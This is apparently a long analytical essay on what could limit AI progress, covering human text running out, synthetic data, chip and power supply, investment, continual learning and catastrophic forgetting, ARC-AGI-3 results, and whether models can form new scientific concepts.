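The 1.57 figure is probably too low for today's developers because it leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Epoch AI notes that models improved during a recent year when training computation hardly grew, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. If spending stayed flat, progress would slow, perhaps severely, but it would continue.

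### The limit on human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and projected when training datasets would grow to that size. They expect this between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size, as many do.

The range is narrow because, with exponential growth, the date depends little on how much text is available. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, their training datasets grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Finding ten times as much text would then postpone the date by less than three years.

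After that date, developers can still train on the old text more than once, although the Dwarkesh Podcast team reports that dozens of passes over the same text work less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They can also use pictures, sound and video, which will take longer to run out. Better filtering has been a large source of progress, but there is a limit to how much it can improve a fixed supply.

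### Why synthetic data can fail or work

The obvious remedy is to have models write more text. Done carelessly, this makes the next model worse. Suppose a correct but unusual explanation appears in one document out of a thousand, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them contains the explanation is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%

A new model trained only on those documents may never learn the explanation, so its own output can't restore what was lost. Each round of training on model output loses more rare material, and the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence that such repeated training makes models stop improving and even get worse.

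Keeping the human text in the collection prevents most of this loss. To go beyond it, developers need to add information that the model's raw output doesn't contain.

A verifier, such as a set of tests for code, is the simplest source of extra information. Even if a model solves a programming problem only once in a hundred attempts, the developer can train the next model on only the solutions that pass, which are far better than the old model's average attempt.

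Search can also produce training data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used a neural network to suggest moves, then looked ahead to find better ones. It trained the network to suggest those better moves without searching, so the next search started from better suggestions. Simulators can supply new experience too. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks, and in such a setting more computation directly produces more data.

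Developers can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Distillation is an excellent way to catch up with the strongest model, but there is no stronger model whose outputs could be used to improve that one.

Much of the material for *K2-Horizon* was already synthetic text. It is less clear how far synthetic text can replace new human text. The Dwarkesh Podcast team didn't test this. They point out that pretraining would lose its main source of progress if synthetic data added little, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

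The shortage of text slows pretraining and makes data more expensive, but it doesn't stop progress while other kinds of training still work. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data and training environments. The shortage will matter most for work that is hard to check, because developers can't easily separate good synthetic examples from bad ones.

### Chips

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Training computation grew fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The training figure has become less certain since early 2025 because the leading companies publish so little. But no company's training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for long, because the company would need a larger share of the world's chips each year.

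Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems. If the two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years.

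After that, they could keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's computing power did too. Chip performance per dollar now grows by a factor of about 1.49 each year, so the world would have to multiply its spending by 4/1.49, or about 2.7, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth in computation will slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips every year and researchers would still find better ways to use them.

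Several bottlenecks in the supply chain could slow growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

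Chip manufacturers are expanding. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 and that its customers still wanted more. But AI chips can't keep taking manufacturing capacity from other products indefinitely. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put AI's share of chip-making capacity at about 15%, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs more factories.

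Chips may also improve more slowly. Part of the past gain came from using less precise numbers, which shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast, but there is little precision left to cut. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is growth of 1.3-fold a year, somewhat slower than the 1.5-fold in DeepMind's calculation.

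Training new models and serving users compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand for output was growing about tenfold, although its demand figures are rough. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the price of renting computing power rose by 30% in four months of early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% annually. The chip shortage is already making progress more expensive. It will probably slow progress later, as the largest developers run out of chips they can take from others.

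### Power and data centres

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. The largest site's computing power has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Two more doublings would take it to 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then, so keeping to the trend would require a larger site. But schedules can be brought forward. Epoch AI had earlier expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030.

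A data centre that needs a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, and connecting it to the grid can take longer. Some American developers are therefore building gas power stations beside their data centres, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are also scarce, because orders rose by 70% in 2025.

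The world as a whole isn't about to run out of electricity. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would be around 3% of global demand. Their share is much higher in some places. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate that they will use 9% to 17% of the electricity generated in the US by 2030.

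The IEA's projection does imply a slowdown in computing growth. It has electricity use at AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, or 5.4 times more efficient over five years, so the same projection allows roughly 16 times as much computation:

3 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 16

Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply computing power by 98 in five years. The comparison is rough because the IEA projects how much electricity companies will probably use, not the most that power companies could supply. But it shows that steady growth in computing power would need either much more electricity than the IEA expects or much faster gains in efficiency.

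An older analysis by Epoch AI was more optimistic. It judged training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chip manufacturing as the next. That is about 400 times the computation xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, a level that growth of fivefold a year would reach in less than four years. Beyond roughly 3 × 10³⁰ operations, delays in sending data between chips would also become an obstacle, at least with the networks and training methods of the time. Limited power therefore slows construction and makes it more expensive, particularly where grids are already full, but still allows considerably larger models.

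### Spending and revenue

Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all investment in AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so the next increases depend on outside lenders and investors.

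By Todd's figures, revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google also grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May.

Anthropic's costs are growing as well. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. At the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, computing makes up 54% to 62% of spending. If Anthropic is similar, its total costs were running at roughly $65 billion to $74 billion a year. To cover them, its revenue would have had to grow by about half after May, which is plausible given that it had recently more than tripled in three months.

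It is harder to show that the industry as a whole can earn back its spending. A leading chip is used to train the largest models for about four years after its release. To pay for itself over four years, $1 trillion of equipment must earn $250 billion a year on top of its running costs. If companies bought that much every year for four years, the equipment would together have to earn $1 trillion a year, more than twenty times Anthropic's revenue in May. This test is harsh because buildings outlast chips, older chips can still serve users, and much of the equipment earns money from advertising and other businesses. But it gives an idea of how much AI revenue investors are counting on.

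In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will keep control over their prices, and expects their models to become a low-margin commodity. The price of reaching a fixed test score has been falling at least fivefold a year, so if a company stops improving its models, competitors soon sell the same ability for much less. This is good for customers, but it means that a company investing in one generation of models is also betting on the success of the next.

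So far, lenders and investors have been willing to fund AI's growth. In August 2026, Epoch AI argued from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle (*AI data centers*). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that computation, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly all keep growing until 2030. The report names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

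Of these inputs, money could slow growth most suddenly, because a loss of confidence would reduce chip orders, power projects and training budgets together. The data centres already built would remain, and computing prices might fall. Next year's models are fairly safe, since much of the equipment for them is already running or on order. A target that needs a million times more effective compute is much more exposed to a funding slowdown. It would take six years at DeepMind's rate of tenfold a year, but if spending stayed level it would take about nine years on the optimistic assumption about algorithms and 16 on the lower one.

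### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI development because of accidents, misuse, job losses or fear of what more capable systems might do. Genewein and colleagues list measures that already exist or are being prepared, including legal duties that apply above a certain amount of training computation and compulsory tests before release. Local opposition could also slow development. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, reports a warning that rapid growth might lead countries such as the United States to put up new barriers to data centres. Economic and military rivalry makes governments and companies less willing to slow down, and Genewein and colleagues consider a coordinated global policy elusive and perhaps unrealistic. Testing requirements would mostly add cost and delay, but an enforced ban on larger training runs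 could stop the progress that comes from them, even though engineers would still know how to train the larger models. Shortages of chips or power are unlikely to stop that progress this decade.

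## Learning from experience, memory and data efficiency

AI developers need so much text and so many chips partly because their models learn inefficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and a new accountant gets noticeably better at the job over the first six months. Current models need far more practice to learn a skill during training, and they stop learning in any lasting way when training ends. Critics who think current methods lack something essential cite these two weaknesses most often.

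### Three places to keep what a model learns

Suppose an AI agent works for an accounting firm, and a colleague tells it that one client's financial year ends in June. It could keep that fact in its context window, in a stored note or in its weights. People call all three "memory", which causes a lot of confusion.

A fact placed in the context window is available immediately and needs no training, but space is limited. A person who read throughout every working day for a year would take in about 30 million words, or 40 million tokens. The 512,000-token window of *K2-Horizon* holds 1.3% of that. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a window large enough for the whole year would need about 6,100 times as many comparisons.

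An agent can store any number of notes indefinitely. But a note is useful only if the agent identifies the fact as worth saving and later checks its notes when the fact is relevant. A chatbot that remembers a user's name from last month normally relies on such a note, and its weights are the same as in everyone else's copy.

A model can use knowledge stored in its weights without looking it up. Weights can also hold knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a sense of which invoices look odd. Everything a model learns in pretraining and RL goes into its weights, but it is difficult to add more later without damaging the model.

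### The case that models learn too poorly

The most sweeping criticism comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called large language models a dead end. He was speaking in a September 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*. As the host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises it, Sutton's argument is that these models can't learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture however large the models get, and an agent with that architecture won't need a separate training phase.

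Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a slightly more favorable view than his earlier "dead end". He mainly argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

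Patel agrees about the problem but disagrees about the solution. In 2025 he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has to play from the notes alone. But in his Dwarkesh Podcast reply to Sutton, he argued that imitation learning and RL complement each other, and that some future kind of fine-tuning during use might replicate continual learning. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

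Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does well. He expected current methods to keep improving models for a while, then stall before producing one that generalises as well as people do.

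François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, has defined intelligence since 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he and his colleagues argue that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. They say human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

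The four arguments share the inference that scaling gives a model more examples but doesn't reduce the number it needs. The pretraining formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can be used to check this, because it estimates how much less text a larger model needs to reach the same loss. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model of unlimited size would still need about 320 billion tokens to match its loss by the formula's original constants, or 190 billion by the corrected ones. Increasing size alone therefore reduces the text needed by a factor of four to seven at most.

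By a common estimate, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on more than 100,000 times as much, and cutting that by a factor of seven would still leave more than 14,000 times as much as the child's total.

Supporters of current methods reply that this enormous amount of training is needed only once. Millions of copies then share the result, and supporters care more about how quickly each copy learns a new task. They add that evolution gave people a head start that isn't measured by the number of words a child encounters. Sutskever accepts that for sight and movement, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

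Some of the inefficiency also comes from how developers train models. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's first set of puzzles, in which the solver must use a few pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and colleagues, solves roughly 20% to 34% of these puzzles without pretraining, by training a new network on each one. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the ones it would be tested on.

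Both systems did badly on the harder ARC-AGI-2, scoring about 4% and 7%. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, has reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private leaderboard, using a model about fifty times larger and a lot of synthetic data. Researchers can evidently get much more out of a small amount of data than commercial pretraining does, at least on tidy puzzles where a few basic concepts recur.

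### Why new training overwrites old skills

The obvious way to make a model learn on the job is to keep training it on whatever happens at work. A network with two weights shows what goes wrong. Its output is

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A model that outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because *x*₂ is zero here, *w*₂ has no effect on the error, and training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The model now gives the right answer for the new task, but its output for (1, 1) is 4 instead of 2.

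The network could have solved both tasks, since *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 fits them exactly. Fitting the new example alone did not require a change to *w*₂. Training on the old and new examples together would have found the shared solution.

Training a model on new material can damage skills it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each weight in a large model contributes to many skills, so a change that improves the model's bookkeeping might slightly worsen its French. Pretraining avoids the problem by shuffling all the training data together. Developers can later mix old data into new training, a method known as replay, but they have to choose material that covers every skill they want to keep and pay to train on it again.

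How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that RL caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on demonstrations when both taught the new task equally well. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so it tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does, whereas training on demonstrations can change its behavior much more.

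A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, although the later tasks were no harder. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network always has fresh ones. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The *Nature* experiments don't establish that, because they tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, which a network can do even if it has forgotten the earlier ones.

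### Longer contexts and written memory

The most widely used remedy does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's models, like Cursor's, write a summary when the context fills up, a step known as compaction. Summaries lose details. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra therefore also keeps notes from one context window to the next in Codex, the company's programming tool, and can search earlier ones. Faisal describes a prize-winning system by Alexis Fox and colleagues that, instead of summarizing, stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search this record by writing code.

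This approach has large practical advantages. A user can read a note, correct it or delete it, and one client's secrets don't end up in a model that serves another. A bad note is also much easier to undo than a bad change to the weights.

But the model has to reread its notes every time, whereas a person who practises a skill eventually stops needing instructions. Patel's saxophone student couldn't learn to play from notes alone, however good they were. This limitation matters less when the reader is already skilled. An experienced saxophonist can do a lot with a page of advice about a new piece, and a pretrained model has already practised many tasks.

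### Small added modules

Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition. In the most popular version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a layer that used to compute *Wx* computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

*W* is the original grid of weights, and *A* and *B* are two thin grids that hold the new learning. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, *A* and *B* together have about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many. A company could keep a separate module of these thin grids for each customer, and removing the module restores the original model exactly.

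While the module is switched on, however, it affects everything the model does. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught a language model new facts in three ways, then retested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions unrelated to the new material. Retraining all the weights cut its score by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%.

Their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, cut it by only 11% while teaching the new facts equally well. The model has a large built-in table of memory entries and looks up only a few for each token. Training changes only the entries that the model uses unusually heavily for the new material, so most old knowledge stays untouched.

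This is the best evidence here that forgetting is an engineering problem with room for improvement, but it falls far short of showing that a model could keep learning through a year of work. If each round of learning removed 11% of the remaining score, ten rounds would leave 31% of the original. The experiment also taught facts, which are easier to confine to a few entries than skills such as negotiating or designing experiments.

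### Training during use

For some problems, it helps to update a model's weights before it answers. In test-time training, a system takes the few examples that come with a puzzle, makes more by rotating them or swapping their colours, and briefly trains on them. Entrants used this method to reach 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls it a breakthrough technique. But these systems usually discard the weight changes before the next puzzle, which avoids overwriting earlier learning but also means that they don't retain what they learned from the puzzle.

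Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make the changes last in a 2025 experiment called SEAL. Their model read a passage, wrote study notes about what it implied, and trained on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage, and RL rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the passage and its notes. The result suggests that a model can learn to write useful training material for itself. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

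Updating weights for each user would also be commercially awkward. Companies test a model before releasing it, and one that kept changing afterwards would need continual testing. Serving a million customers cheaply also depends on most customers sharing the same weights, which is one reason to prefer updating only small modules.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

A more ambitious idea is to build a network in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. Suppose each new experience moves a weight a fixed fraction of the way towards the value that would suit that experience best. A fast weight that moves 10% of the way each time keeps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its old value after 100 experiences, or less than 0.003%. A slow weight that moves 0.1% each time keeps about 90%. The fast weights can learn the current task, while the slow ones change much only if many experiences move them in the same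 direction.

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google built a language model called Hope along these lines in 2025. Its blocks of weights update at different intervals, and it did somewhat better than comparable transformers on language and long-context tests. But the models had only about a billion weights, so the results don't show whether the design could learn from months of experience at the scale of GPT or Claude.

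Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture* goes further. It proposes an agent in which every component learns continually and every weight has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns. In the two-weight example, such an agent might learn to change *w*₁ slowly because it matters to an old task. The agent would also create its own concepts and subtasks. The proposal is a research programme for a different kind of system, and Oak Lab has not yet shown that it works at scale.

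### The test case: ARC-AGI-3

Chollet and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a system learns something new by trying things out. It has 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

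The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An agent that needs 20 actions where a typical successful person needs 10 scores 25%. The software stops the agent after five times as many actions as that person needs. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the test measures how much experience of the game a player needs, not how much computation.

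*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, which looked like strong evidence for Chollet's view. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. The standard test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

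OpenAI's researchers ran the 25 public games again with software that kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. With the same weights, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

GPT-6 Astra arrived in September. By then the standard software let a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The alternative, called the provider adapter, preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 private games at each setting for how much the model reasons:

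| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. A fair comparison is 62.7% with 98.6% at maximum effort, or 54.8% with 99.9% at high effort.

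Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With effort set to "none", the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the ordinary history must have helped too. With the standard software, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps it did more of its reasoning in its visible replies when it couldn't reason privately, and those replies were kept for the next turn.

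These results support the view that context can substitute for changes to the weights, since a model with frozen weights learned dozens of unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even when AI could solve the games.

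The results for written notes are less encouraging. Under the standard software, Astra had to select what to write down and then rely on those notes, and its score fell by more than a third at maximum effort. Later models are better at this. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the adapter, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

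A strong agent can also rely on notes alone. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open Chinese model on a single processor. It tries a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files. It never trains on the test games and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

Such software sometimes does the learning for the model. In early tests on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with hand-built software, but the same software left it at 0% on another game. The adapter is different because it contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers and rejects software made for the benchmark. People can also remember their own thoughts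 while they play.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the training data for developers' models included a great deal of material like the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training data.

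Astra's adapter run at high effort cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for each human attempt. People remain much more efficient in computation, but the gap will probably shrink as the price of running models falls, so it is weak evidence about whether current technologies can lead to more capable systems.

The benchmark's biggest limitation here is its length. People can finish a game within about 20 minutes, and nothing learned in one game has to help in the next. Astra has shown that it can learn within an afternoon, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent gets better at a job over six months. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but declines to call it AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to test the invention of new ideas in its next benchmark. By the measure of Chollet's test, efficient learning of a new game was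 the gap in March, but that gap had closed by September.

### Evolution or discovery

Most of the remedies extend current methods. Notes, search, compaction, LoRA, replay and test-time training all work with today's transformers. Sparse memory needs an extra component and Hope needs a partly new design, but both still learn from text by adjusting weights to reduce prediction errors. Oak would be a paradigm shift because the system would learn throughout its life in a single process, instead of being pretrained and then used with frozen weights.

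AI companies can also work around this problem in a way that employers of people cannot. They can collect experience from millions of copies of a model and use it to train the next version, as Cursor does every few hours. No single copy learns on the job, but every copy of the next version can use what one copy finds out. This works well for common tasks, but much less well for learning the habits of one accounting firm, which produces little data and may not want to share it.

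Next year's models don't need a new discovery. They will have longer contexts and better notes, and Astra shows how much those can add. An AGI at the level of the median person is a harder case. A model that reads well and has good notes may be enough if most of what a worker learns in a year can be written down. But if much of it is practised judgement, the agent will need lasting changes to its weights. Experiments so far have made such changes only for facts or short tasks, usually with some forgetting.

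Researchers have several approaches to that problem, but they can't yet predict how much any of them will help. Nobody has published a curve showing how learning on the job improves with compute, like the one OpenAI published for reasoning with o1. Failures are also easy to miss, because a model may forget a skill that nobody tests. Combining known methods seems more likely to solve continual learning than replacing the transformer, since sparse memory has already removed most of the forgetting in one small case.

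## Forming new concepts and understanding the physical world

An AI system that learns a new job acquires skills that people already have. To go well beyond human knowledge, it might also have to come up with ideas that nobody has had, as physicists once did with the idea of a force. Some researchers think systems trained on human writing can't do this, however large they become.

### The abstraction barrier

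Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, formulated the hypothesis. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Current models learn mostly from material in which people have already turned the world into concepts.
2. This teaches the models to use and recombine those concepts, which is different from forming new ones.
3. Going far beyond human knowledge requires new concepts.
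4. So current models can outdo people in speed and memory, but they can't go far beyond human knowledge.

Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. Lerchner himself goes further, arguing that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. If he is right, no purely digital system could discover such concepts, even one that works nothing like today's.

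The first premise is true of pretraining but less so of reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from the results of its own attempts. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas missing from human games and turned them into practice positions. Four grandmasters got better at these positions after studying AlphaZero's moves. This is hard to reconcile with Lerchner's stronger claim, unless the rules of chess count as concepts that people supplied. But most of the world lacks the exact rules and perfect simulator that chess has.

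Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the second premise in more detail in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. His example is general relativity. He argues that Einstein couldn't have reached it by induction, because there were very few observations to learn from, or deduced its axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have done the rest of the work if given Einstein's assumptions, but considers it structurally incapable of making the jump to those assumptions.

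The history makes the jump look a little smaller. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces in 1854, Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita published the calculus for working with them by 1900, and Hermann Minkowski joined space and time into one geometry in 1908. Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he learned about Riemann's geometry from a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, in 1912. One could describe his result, that gravity is the curvature of space and time, as a recombination of existing ideas, but it was also one of the most original thoughts anyone has had. So the second premise needs a way to tell which combinations count as new concepts. Without one, its supporters can always say that whatever a machine produces is mere recombination.

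Whether the third premise holds depends on whether the target is AGI or ASI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, greatly extended biologists' knowledge without changing their idea of what a protein is. The median person doesn't found new sciences, so an AGI at that level wouldn't have to form a concept like "force". But an ASI has to beat teams of experts, who sometimes need a new idea. Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of AGIs might get past the barrier even if it stops each of them individually.

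### Models that know only the past

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

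They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1680 could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, many generations of researchers and much better instruments. A fair comparison would give the model those things too.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an easier version. The system would know only what people knew in 1911 and would have to derive something like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI. Passing would be very strong evidence, but failing would show very little, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

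Several people have tried to build models of this kind. Zhang (2026) describes one attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily* on the prospects for Einstein-style discoveries by AI. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it clues to later physics. The clues included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of a photon. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers just imitated the language of old physics books.

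*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, probably the largest published model of this kind, which was trained on English text from before 1931. To test whether it could learn something unfamiliar, the researchers showed it examples of short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved a few. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger versions of the model do better on this test, but the improvement with size is slow.

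The test is hard to run well because later knowledge gets into the training data. Old books can have modern introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered for this, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still reached talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff date, and it shouldn't be able to answer questions about those events. Some models pass the first check reasonably well, but according to the paper, this isn't enough to rule out leaks.

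Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

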